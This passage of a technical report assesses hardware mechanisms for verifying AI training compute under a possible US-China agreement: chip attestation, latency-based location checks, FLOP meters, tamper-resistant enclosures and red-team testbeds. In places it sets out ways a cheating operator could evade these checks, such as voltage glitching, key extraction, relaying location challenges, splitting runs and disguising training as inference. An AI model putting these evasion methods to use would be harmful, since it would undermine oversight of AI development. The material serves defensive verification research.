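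## Chip identity, location and metering built into the hardware

Taps and recomputation collect evidence from outside the accelerator. Chip designers can also build some of the evidence collection into the hardware, so that each chip signs records of its identity, its location and how much it has computed. Identity checks are already a commercial product, and location checks began to spread among cloud companies in late 2026. Secure meters exist only as designs and partial prototypes.

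### Identity

An identity check starts with a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. When an H100 starts, secure boot confirms that its firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip, carries Nvidia's signature. The chip then measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip.

Nvidia now offers this check as a free service called Fleet Intelligence. As Nvidia describes it, a small program on the customer's machines collects the signed measurements and sends them to a company server. The server compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or fail for each chip, daily or on demand.

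Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips by the company's count, Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). That is about one in 200 of the AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count. Some of the monitored chips may not be able to sign attestations, because the service supports attestation only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, without attestation.

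Attestation is at or near level 9 for a cloud company that wants to know whether its chips run genuine firmware. A government trying to fake the answer is a harder case, because it can physically tamper with the chip in its own laboratory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, describes the usual physical attack on secure boot. The attacker installs altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, so that a bad signature passes. Designers can defend against this by repeating the check. At the time of the report, however, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing, the technology behind attestation, could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers have also repeatedly broken older technologies of this kind, such as Intel's SGX.

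### A registry of keys

A treaty registry would list the public key of every covered chip, along with its owner and the data hall where it is declared to be. Inspectors would collect the keys at the factory and update the list whenever an owner moved, sold or scrapped a chip. To check a hall of 10,000 accelerators, the secretariat would send each one a new random number to sign. A recorded reply to an earlier check would fail because it would contain a signature for a different number.

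Some chips would stop replying for innocent reasons. If 5% of the hall's 10,000 chips failed each year, 500 would stop replying, and a state could report working chips as broken and move them somewhere else. 500 H100s running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Inspectors would therefore need to see the chips reported as broken or take them away.

Someone also has to confirm that the list of chip keys is correct. Nvidia lets customers check attestation against a locally stored table of keys, without contacting the company. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factories publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them. Chinese accelerators would need the same arrangement, since an American verifier has no more reason to trust a Chinese company's keys than China has to trust Nvidia's.

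A good test would register every chip made on one production line, and both governments would record the chips' keys. Some months later, inspectors would try to account for each one, either in its declared data hall or on a scrap list. Meanwhile, a laboratory with state-level equipment would try to extract keys from a few of the chips, to find out how long that takes and whether it leaves traces.

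### Location

A valid signature does not show where the chip is, because an operator could forward the random number to a chip in another country and pass back its reply. Forwarding adds delay, so a server at a known location, called a landmark, measures how long the reply takes.

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply to a verifier's signal arrives within 1 ms, the chip is at most 150 km away, because the signal has to go out and back. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 100 km. A verifier that doesn't control the whole route should use 150 km, because the owner could use a radio link, which is nearly as fast as light in empty space.

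A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 17 ms to reply to a landmark server in Singapore, so it could not pass for a chip there unless somebody had extracted its key. Slow networks and long cables make chips look farther away than they are. Replies to several landmarks narrow down the chip's location, because it has to be within range of all of them.

The reply time also includes the time the chip takes to sign. The verifier can safely subtract only the chip's fastest possible signing time, and each millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 km to the limit.

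*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a 2024 estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Circles with a radius of 150 km around forty landmarks would cover only about 2% of the world's land. Export controls can use much looser distance limits, because a landmark in Kuala Lumpur that places a chip within 1,000 km shows that the chip is not in mainland China. A treaty that ties chips to declared halls would need landmarks near those halls, including inside China.

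Even then, the check could not reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The check also would not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia over the internet would pass every location check.

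### From an optional tool to a condition of sale

Location checks moved from proposals into commercial use between late 2025 and late 2026. In December 2025, Nvidia presented what became Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers would install themselves. TechInformed, citing Reuters, wrote that the service would start with Blackwell chips and estimate a chip's location from the chip's own readings and the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

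In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States. It did not give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to companies that refused.

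Fleet Intelligence can help an honest company show American export officials where its chips are, but it is a weaker check on a dishonest one because its data-collection program runs on the customer's own machines. Nvidia's technical description also covers signatures on a chip's configuration, but not on a timed location reply. Nvidia plans to keep sending people to customers' sites to confirm that its products are still there.

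Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would have the US Commerce Department require a way to detect whether advanced chips sent abroad have been diverted to countries such as China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His recollection is weak evidence, though Nvidia's announcement later that month also suggests that tracking is feasible.

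In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it had passed one every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act might not put a location function into any chip. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism, and periodic on-site audits would qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a smuggler could move evidence before the auditors arrived.

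In a harder trial, designed for treaty use, landmark servers would check the locations of a few hundred chips over ordinary networks for several months, to measure how often chips at their declared locations fail the check. A red team that owned some of the chips would move them, speed up their connections and try to copy their keys.

### Three designs for a meter

A meter counts the FLOP a chip performs, and some designs also stop the chip when it reaches a limit. Ansari compares three ways to build a meter.

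| Design | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Uses circuits already present in chips such as the H100 | Needs no new silicon | Firmware can reach the counters, which engineers built for debugging |
| Many small security blocks | Spreads thousands of tiny licence checkers across the chip | An attacker has to deal with many of them | Every block is physically exposed, and the chip needs a new design |
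| Guarantee processor | Puts a separate, protected processor between the chip and the outside world | Easier to enclose and audit | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |

In James Petrie's design, small circuit blocks on a chip each have an allowance that falls as the chip works. To refill it, the block generates a random number, and an outside authority signs a licence containing that number. If the allowance runs out, the block disables logic that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks limit the chip's total work, so a licence for 10²¹ FLOP would not show whether the chip had used them on a declared run.

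The guarantee processor is the central part of FlexHEG, which the earlier assessments rated as lacking a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne place either this processor or a component they call an interlock on the data path into the accelerator. The interlock can then check what enters and leaves without anyone having to trust the accelerator's internal workings.

The interlock's position determines how much traffic it can monitor and how much computing it needs. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (Nvidia's fast connection between nearby chips) and 128 gigabytes a second over the route to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the memory traffic would take computing equal to 11% of the chip's capacity, compared with 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for the route to the wider network.

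The network route is therefore the cheapest place for an interlock and the easiest to retrofit, because operators can replace the network card that links a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own network cards in its NVL72 systems. But an interlock on the network card would miss the traffic that the 72 chips in an NVL72 rack exchange over NVLink.

By April 2025, a FlexHEG prototype was taking high-resolution power measurements, which would be only one of the full system's inputs. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to bring the complete design to readiness level 5 or 6. Ansari puts metering at level 2 or 3 today.

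### Attesting a whole training run

A meter on one chip would never register a violation of the reference agreement. If 10,000 H100s share a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, each does only 10²¹. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator, on its own, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. An operator could also pass off one long run as several unrelated ones. The verifier therefore needs a signed record of which chips worked together and on what.

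Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can supply part of this record. A TEE is a protected area of a chip that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what runs in it. In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were building systems that use TEEs to show how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's version, the processor and the accelerator sign a record of the software they load at startup, and the code and data they load later are signed with a temporary key. An auditor can check the developer's full logs against these signatures. The signatures make a record harder to falsify, but the operator can still run other software that leaves no record.

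It is unclear to what extent current products can do this for a large cluster. In April 2025, Nvidia's early release of confidential computing worked only within a single server. Ansari wrote a year later that it still did not support several accelerators working together, but based this on a 2024 report. That report also said Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support this. Nvidia now sells that generation and the one after it, so the limit may no longer apply to chips within a server or a rack.

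Fleet Intelligence does not provide the support across thousands of servers that a frontier run needs. Its attestation confirms each chip's firmware separately, so 100,000 chips could all pass while training one undeclared model.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processors record which chips are in a cluster as it forms. Each processor receives a list of the chips that its own chip may send data to, and encrypts the traffic so that only those chips can read it. If the treaty's secretariat had to approve the lists before releasing the keys, it would know which chips were in each cluster. To reduce computation, a sender uses the same key for all its recipients, so an attacker who broke into one chip could read or forge the traffic of every chip that sends to it.

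### Counting FLOP across the cluster

Adding up the meters can count the same operations twice, because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B with a count of 2,000. Chip B does 1,000 more and sends the result back with a count of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, the total is 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations.

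Petrie and Aarne avoid the double counting by having each interlock keep a separate figure for every chip and attach the whole list to the data it sends. The recipient keeps the higher figure for each chip. In the example, A's final list shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. For a million sources, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange.

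An operator could also split a large run into smaller ones by loading the half-finished model from one run into the next, disguised as ordinary data. The interlock therefore logs a hash of everything that enters from outside, and an auditor has to confirm either that the data is genuine or that its hash existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, an operator would need ten consecutive runs to reach 10²⁷, and the delays alone would take more than two years.

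The scheme assumes that each interlock has an accurate figure for how much its own chip has computed. Petrie and Aarne suggest taking this figure from performance counters, the chip's instructions or its power use, which brings back the original metering problem. If an operator made one chip's figure too low, every total that included it would also be too low. The guarantee processor could rerun a random sample of the declared operations, but this would reveal wrong results more easily than undeclared work done between those operations.

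Testers could first fit interlocks to a few servers, train a small model on them and compare the interlocks' count with an independently known total. A red team could then try to run extra work without the interlocks counting it.

### China's objections and a test for both sides

An American company currently holds the keys and signs the firmware for these functions, and American politicians support them as a way to enforce export controls. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States to carry a tag showing which country it goes to. So the location function that a treaty might use to reassure China is being introduced as a way to deny it chips.

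Beijing has warned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities to its products, and officials blocked Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews, according to Parameter. Parameter is a weak source on Chinese policy, but such suspicion would be reasonable. Nvidia told CNBC that its monitoring software has no kill switch, according to Vietnam Star, but a later update could add one. Petrie and Aarne describe how new firmware might make existing accelerators require regular authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Foster plans to introduce a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

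As with network taps, the maker's nationality affects readiness as well as politics. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to some Chinese customers, but Fleet Intelligence cannot attest chips of that generation. Accelerators from Chinese companies are outside Nvidia's system. A US-China agreement would have to cover all of these chips.

An interlock that doesn't depend on the accelerator's maker is therefore a better starting point for a treaty than Nvidia's service. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to build trust in such an interlock. Its designers could publish the design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Inspectors might miss a subtle change, such as the altered trace chemicals that Cankaya describes, so the interlock could also use three processors from different manufacturers and accept a result only when at least two agree.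 Updates could require signatures from several governments, so that no government could turn the meter into an off-switch on its own.

A small joint trial could test all of this. Engineers from both countries would order network cards containing guarantee processors, built to a published design by several manufacturers. They would scan a random sample and install the rest in a few racks of H200s and a few racks of Chinese accelerators. The Chinese team, acting as the prover, would try to make the meters undercount a training run, while the American team would try to use the meters to stop the chips or learn more than the agreed total. The teams would then swap roles. An update signed by only one government should fail on every card. The cards would also need a sealed enclosure, because a team with access to the wiring could feed the processors false data.

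## Tamper-resistant enclosures for accelerator boards

A signed meter reading is unreliable if the chip's owner can open the hardware undetected. The owner could disconnect a sensor, copy the private key that signs the reports, or feed the guarantee processor false data, and the reports would still carry valid signatures. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes research by Daniel Genkin, a professor there, that exposed major weaknesses in trusted execution environments, which sign such reports.

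The enclosure is a separate milestone. It doesn't measure the workload, but the functions that do so depend on it. Petrie and Aarne divide FlexHEG development into four projects, including the enclosure, which would provide the physical security that the guarantee processor needs.

### The barrier and its sensors

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) describes an enclosure that holds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. The enclosure could also hold several accelerators that share a guarantee processor.

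The simplest version is tamper-evident and relies on seals, locks and cameras. Petrie and Aarne expect it to be faster to build, since it probably needs neither a battery nor a way to disable the chip. They note reports that attackers could break some Cold War seals, though it would be hard to break the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without detection.

A tamper-responsive enclosure detects intrusions. In one design, a thin conductor winds back and forth across the inside of the box, and a circuit continuously measures its capacitance, the charge it holds at a given voltage. In another, the circuit measures the resistance of a wire mesh. Drilling through the conductor or the mesh changes the reading. A third design sends radio signals around the inside of the box and checks whether they arrive in the usual pattern. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, its prototype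 had been tested only with metal probes, so they could not say how well it would detect a glass or plastic tool.

An attacker might avoid cutting the barrier, so the box also needs sensors for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage, temperature and sudden temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each trigger the response independently, so that disabling one component doesn't defeat the system. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the machine.

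An enclosure can also do without the battery if the barrier serves as a physical unclonable function. A circuit measures the barrier's manufacturing differences and calculates a secret key from them, which exists only while the circuit is using it. A hole changes the measurements, so the circuit can no longer produce the right key, and anything encrypted with that key becomes unreadable. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes this from the fingerprints that some chips derive from their own memory cells, which do not protect the rest of the chip. The key is vulnerable while in use because it travels along wires that an attacker could probe. Designers can place those wires where nobody can reach them without destroying the barrier.

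### Wiping the keys and disabling the chip

When a sensor trips, the enclosure erases the private key that signs the chip's reports, along with any other secrets inside. The owner then cannot forge a report, and a thief cannot read the model. The chip should also send a regular "all OK" signal, and a missing signal should prompt an inspection.

An accelerator still works after its enclosure erases the signing key. The owner could move it to an undeclared hall, where nobody expects reports from it. To prevent its use there, the enclosure could also erase a key that the chip needs to start up, or damage the chip permanently.

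Petrie and Aarne compare several ways a tamper-resistant enclosure could damage the chip it protects. Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under a high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only if they are in the right state, and the enclosure would then close them all at once. This is very effective, but the chipmaker has to include the antifuses in the original design. Large capacitors, which store charge and release it in a damaging surge, require no change to the main chip, so they suit retrofits.

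A tamper response that can destroy a chip would worry any state that already suspects foreign accelerators of containing off-switches. Petrie and colleagues keep this response physically separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely and no update to the meter's software could destroy a data centre.

The reference agreement may not need enclosures that disable the chip when tampered with. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for verification, provided that nobody can tamper with many devices undetected. Disabling the chip matters more when a state promises something about future use, because a broken seal won't deter a government that decides to break its promise openly. The agreement is meant to give warning of large runs, and broken seals across a hall would be a warning if inspectors saw them in time.

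### What a closed box leaves open

An intact enclosure shows that nobody has opened it since it was sealed, but not that its contents were sound at the time. A factory could already have altered the chip. A company could also have diverted some accelerators before the guarantee processors were installed, and hardware that never had an enclosure remains outside the scheme.

Attacks can also succeed without breaching the enclosure. Software flaws let an attacker in over the network. Power use leaks information, and researchers have used current probes outside the board to recognise training. A guarantee processor in a perfect enclosure would still undercount if its instructions contained an error.

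Frequent hardware replacement helps the defender a little. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* assumes that accelerators last about three years, or that owners upgrade every two, so a laboratory that learns to open one generation has to start again with the next if the makers fix the flaw. But the enclosure's designers have to start again too, because a box that fits tightly around one board may not fit its successor, and the enclosure's readiness level would then drop.

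### Cooling, cables and repairs

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to leave the enclosure. If the tamper-resistant barrier sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. A layer that adds a thermal resistance of 0.01 °C per watt would make the chip run 12 °C hotter at full power.

The barrier can instead go around both the chip and the cooler, but then air or liquid has to carry heat through it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that air could pass through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, while radio sensors check that the foam keeps its shape. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. Either method has to remove a lot of heat, since the accelerators in a rack of 72 give off about 86 kilowatts.

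Attackers can also use the power cables for voltage attacks like the one on secure boot, so sensors inside the enclosure have to monitor the supply. Data connections need encryption wherever they leave the protected area. With an enclosure around a single board, the fast links to neighbouring chips would need encryption, which would use some computing capacity, while an enclosure around a rack keeps those links inside. Newer hardware may reduce this burden, because Nvidia's Rubin generation has rack-scale encryption, according to VentureBeat.

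Repairs conflict with sealing, because an enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it. If 5% of chips fail each year, as in the earlier example of a treaty registry, a sealed server with eight chips has a 29% chance of lasting three years without a failure, and a sealed rack of 72 has almost no chance. The rack would need to start with about 84 chips to have 72 working after three years, on average. An ordinary operator can replace chips as they fail, but a sealed rack must contain its spares from the first day, with the space and cooling to run them.

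Spare chips also require a network that can route around a failed one. That is easier in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU pods, where they connect to one another in a grid.

The alternative is to open the enclosure under supervision. A hall of 10,000 accelerators with the same failure rate would have about ten failures a week, and any of the repairs could hide tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the project to develop maintenance rules along with the enclosure.

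### False triggers and cost

If each enclosure triggered by mistake once in 100 years on average, a hall with 10,000 separately enclosed accelerators would have about 100 false triggers a year. If each false trigger destroyed a chip, the hall would lose about 3% of its accelerators over three years.

That loss alone is more than developers would ordinarily accept for the whole system. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong support from the top. If 256 H100s and their servers are worth $12 million, as in the network-tap estimates, each accelerator accounts for about $47,000. The enclosure and the guarantee processor would then have to share an allowance of $470 to $940 per accelerator in the ordinary case, or about $2,300 under regulation.

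An owner who opens an enclosure and fails to hide it can also blame a faulty sensor, which is believable in a data hall that reports two faults a week. The parties need to know the normal rate of false triggers before they can treat an extra trigger as suspicious.

A staged response to tampering would limit the harm from false alarms. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* describes a prototype for battlefield electronics that recognises four types of physical attack and two normal conditions, sheltered and exposed. Its layered response and recovery scheme reduced false alarms. But delay helps an attacker, so an accelerator's enclosure should probably wipe the signing key at the first sign of tampering and permanently damage the accelerator only when several sensors detect an attack. A mistaken wipe would cause an interruption and require inspectors to visit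 and register a new key, which is much cheaper than replacing the accelerator.

### What certified modules have achieved

Makers of small devices have already solved much of this problem. A cryptographic coprocessor is a separate computer, often on a plug-in card, that stores secret keys and does encryption for a larger machine. The US government certifies the security of these devices, including their tamper-responsive enclosures, under a standard called FIPS 140 (currently FIPS 140-3), whose highest rating is Level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating in April 2025, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor.

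One of these products is much larger than a card. HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines* describes that company's ENFORCER SRX1 as the first cloud-ready server with a Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the standard. The description reads like the vendor's own advertising, but it suggests that a protective barrier can enclose a whole working server. An AI server would need to release far more heat through that barrier than a machine built to protect cryptographic keys.

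The certificates are weaker evidence that an enclosure would withstand attack by a government laboratory. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. IBM and Private Machines publish little about their defences. This is common in the field, where attackers tend to have the advantage and secrecy slows them down. FlexHEG's designers want to publish everything so that rival governments can check for backdoors. An enclosure that has resisted attack partly because its design is secret might fail once the design is published.

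Accelerators have no equivalent certificate. Petrie and colleagues point out that no existing tamper-protection standard suits AI chips, so regulators have no standard to require and manufacturers have none to meet.

### Prototypes since 2025

Work on enclosures for AI hardware has begun, but the public evidence is thin. In a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, the start-up TamperSec says it develops enclosures that prevent attackers from making nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. The new engineer would design parts including sensor layers and conductive traces. A team listed in PL Network's directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. Neither the advertisement nor the directory entry gives test results.

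BSides Las Vegas' August talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes tests of small explosive charges on an Nvidia P100, an older accelerator, under licensed supervision. Four of eight tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three had little or no clear effect. The speaker called the approach suitable for immediate deployment, which is hard to accept because the tests covered only the destructive part. They did not connect the charge to a tamper sensor, and they left the design of a container for safe shipping and handling to future work. Few data-centre operators would also accept explosives that a faulty sensor might set off.

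These efforts cover parts of an enclosure. Barriers and key wiping are proven products in small modules. Based on published evidence, a complete enclosure for a modern accelerator is probably at readiness level 3, though private work may be further along.

### Board, rack or room

The verifier can draw the protected boundary around one board, a rack or the entire room.

| Boundary | Nearest existing example | Repairs | What a cheating owner must do |
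|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Certified cryptographic coprocessors | Replace the whole sealed board | Open thousands of boxes, one at a time |
| Rack | Private Machines' sealed server, on a smaller scale | Build in spares or open under supervision | Open one box to reach 72 chips |
| Room | High-security government facilities | Ordinary repairs under observation | Get past guards, cameras and inspectors |

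Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's 72-chip system follows a published rack standard called MGX, so one enclosure could serve several products. But each successful break gives access to more chips, and a larger surface has more room for flaws.

The size of the enclosure also affects how many enclosures inspectors must check. If an owner tampers with 100 chips in a hall of 10,000, and each chip's board has its own enclosure, inspectors need about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one, as calculated earlier. If each enclosure instead holds a rack of 72 chips, the hall has 139 racks and the owner needs to open only two. Inspectors would have to check about 108 racks for the same confidence, so they might as well check all 139. Rack enclosures therefore suit a treaty that allows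 regular visits, while board enclosures make more sense where inspectors can examine only a few samples.

Room-level protection borrows methods used to protect government secrets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI models from theft, calls for rooms built to US intelligence agencies' rules. Its measures include shielding against radio leaks, entrances that admit one person at a time, protected cabling and shielded racks for the most sensitive systems.

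These measures are designed to protect the owner, but under the reference agreement the owner is also the party that might cheat. A door that keeps out foreign spies does not stop the hall's own engineers from opening a server, so the other government would need its own cameras or guards inside the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses that network taps must intercept all or almost all communication, so a room that relies on taps has to exclude hidden cables and transmitters as well as prevent theft.

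### Whether to wait for a secure box

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, but they write that very high physical security, together with sophisticated checks on workloads, "could take several years". Early versions may have to compromise on security and might rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras, and wipe a machine's memory if somebody tries to get in.

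Cankaya's system overview for MIRI describes a design that doesn't depend on better enclosures. According to the overview, complete protection against a highly capable opponent is unlikely in the near future, if ever. The design never relies on seals, enclosure keys or signing keys as its only defence. Cameras, sensors or vetted guards monitor the building continuously and record who enters and which devices each person touches. Sensors also check for suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers, and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors check a random sample of seals and other equipment from time to time.

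Guarding the taps, the cables and the small auditing room is easier than protecting every chip, and it is enough because Cankaya's proposal does not rely on trusting the accelerators. A modified accelerator still has to send its results past the taps, and the verifier recomputes a sample of them, so the guards would not have to notice a change inside a chip.

Both plans would start with cameras and seals. Petrie and colleagues would use them only until better enclosures arrive, while Cankaya considers physical monitoring necessary for the foreseeable future. The evidence favours Cankaya for any agreement in the next few years, since no one has yet publicly shown an enclosure that a state cannot defeat. He also wants deployment to take weeks or months, at less than 10% of the hardware's cost and ideally less than 1%.

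Guards create a political problem that enclosures avoid. Cankaya expects the prover to worry that the verifier might turn inspectors or guards into spies, and suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. That seems manageable for an auditing room with three racks, but at dozens of large data centres it would mean the kind of permanent foreign presence that Daley expects states to resist. Even an imperfect enclosure could be useful there if it meant inspectors had to visit only every few months.

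### Tests that would mark progress

The next step is to enclose a current accelerator board and run it at full power in a working rack for several months, next to an identical board without an enclosure. Engineers would compare the boards' temperatures, speed and failure rates. They should also ship the enclosed board, disconnect its power for weeks and replace its coolant, since any of these could trip a sensor. If the enclosure passes, it would be at about level 6, the top of the target range for Ammann and Dalrymple's programme, which includes a box that wipes secrets and disables the chip.

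An independent laboratory should then attack the enclosure with a stated budget, deadline and number of sample boards, and with full access to the design. A state could practise on copies in secret, so the laboratory needs plenty of boards. It should report the cost of the first successful break and of each later one. If each further board cost $10,000 to open, a hall of 10,000 boards would cost $100 million. If one workbench could open one board a day, ten benches would need almost three years, about the working life of the chips.

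The false-trigger rate takes many boards to measure. After 3,000 board-years without a false trigger (for example, 3,000 enclosures running for a year), engineers could be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% a year, which would mean at most about ten false triggers a year in a hall of 10,000. Testing 100 enclosures for a year could not establish a rate below about 3%.

Finally, both governments should inspect random samples. The prover would take some new enclosures apart and compare them with the published design, to check that the verifier has hidden nothing inside. After a year in service, the verifier would examine others for signs of opening, including some that a separate team had secretly opened and resealed. The share of these that inspectors recognise would be used to calculate the treaty's chance of detecting cheating. If they recognised only half of the altered chips, the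 96% chance of detection in the earlier example of 30 random checks would fall to 79%.

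## Adversarial red-team trials as a test of readiness

Most of the tests proposed for taps, recomputation, meters and enclosures end with a red-team trial, because a demonstration cannot show whether a device works against an operator who is trying to cheat. In a demonstration, the builder chooses the workload and the operator cooperates. Under the reference agreement, a state hiding a training run would choose the workload, and its engineers would look for weaknesses the builder had missed.

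Builders can attack their own devices, as Rahman and Tajdari did with their classifier and Kimpson did with a current probe. Both trials exposed a serious weakness. But builders tend to test for flaws they have already thought of, and have a reason to stop once the results look good. An independent team has different ideas and is there to find flaws.

Scher and Thiergart end their report by asking researchers to prototype and stress-test the mechanisms they describe. They doubt, for instance, that workload classifiers would work against a state trying to evade them. In their example, training keeps chips 40% busy and inference 20%. An operator could disguise training by slowing it to match inference, but would then need twice as long or twice as many chips, which a government might accept. They consider it somewhat likely that a competent state could control its chips precisely enough to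 do this, but the way to find out is to try it on working equipment.

Baker and colleagues place red-teaming between the pilot and mass production. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could hold an international competition to attack the system, or that intelligence agencies could attack it.

Red-teaming can begin with a cheaper exercise on paper. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, proposes alternating rounds in which researchers list ways to hide a training run, look for a verification method that would catch each one, then try to defeat those methods. Its list of ways to evade a data-centre inspection includes doctored logs and concealed hardware. These rounds can eliminate a weak design before anyone builds it, but they cannot find faults in the built system, such as a software error or a badly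 fitted cable.

### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing has the most developed public plan for attacking a complete verification system. It is building a testbed inside a government-funded research institute in Europe, which runs computing clusters for domestic users and has agreed to host verification equipment on machines running live workloads.

The first configuration retrofits two servers, each with eight H100s, and tests three claims:

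- Where the computing runs. A circuit board built around an FPGA starts before the server does, checks the firmware of the server's components and gives the server a fixed identity. An audit then ties that identity to a physical location.
- How the operator uses it. The operator signs a manifest of its jobs. The board signs power readings, while a programmable network card and a traffic shaper limit and measure the data going in and out. Another machine in the cluster checks whether these readings fit the manifest.
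- What model the servers have loaded. Trusted execution environments in the processors and accelerators attest to the software and the model.

The checking machine then issues a signed receipt linked to the previous one, so that nobody can remove a receipt unnoticed. The equipment records measurements of the traffic but not its contents, which protects customers' data but also prevents a verifier from later comparing a rerun with what crossed the cable. Lucid plans to build separate recomputation prototypes for red teams to attack in its partners' clusters.

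Lucid builds and repairs the system, but the host institute controls the attacks. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid does not review it in advance. Amodo describes the red team as government-funded. The attackers will try to alter firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, hide or flood network traffic, read information from side channels and tamper with the hardware. The parties agree on publication rules before testing begins, and the results, including negative findings, are published.

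The project runs for 18 months and has four acceptance targets:

- The system estimates from power draw how much computing the H100s have done, with an error of at most 10% against benchmarks.
- It detects when somebody moves a GPU without authorisation.
- It detects network traffic above approved thresholds.
- Lucid fixes every vulnerability found that rates High or Critical on the usual severity scale.

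Lucid calls the result an attacked pilot, meaning that outsiders have attacked a complete system on working hardware and the results are public. A system that failed badly would still qualify. Lucid could also meet its fourth target after many successful attacks, as long as it repaired the serious flaws. Readers should therefore check whether the red team attacked again after the repairs.

Lucid does not appear to have published any results yet. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the fifteen-person company closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November. Lucid sells evidence about where AI models run, so its customers and investors would prefer a good result. Its promise to publish failures is more valuable because it came before the tests.

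Lucid Computing also has a more modest site in Sunnyvale, California. The company's *Lab Access Program* offers qualified researchers free use of a cabinet in a commercial data centre if they agree to publish their findings. The site suits trials of power sensors, cable taps and physical audits. It lacks the fast networks that link chips for training, and Lucid does not guarantee that it will have any GPUs.

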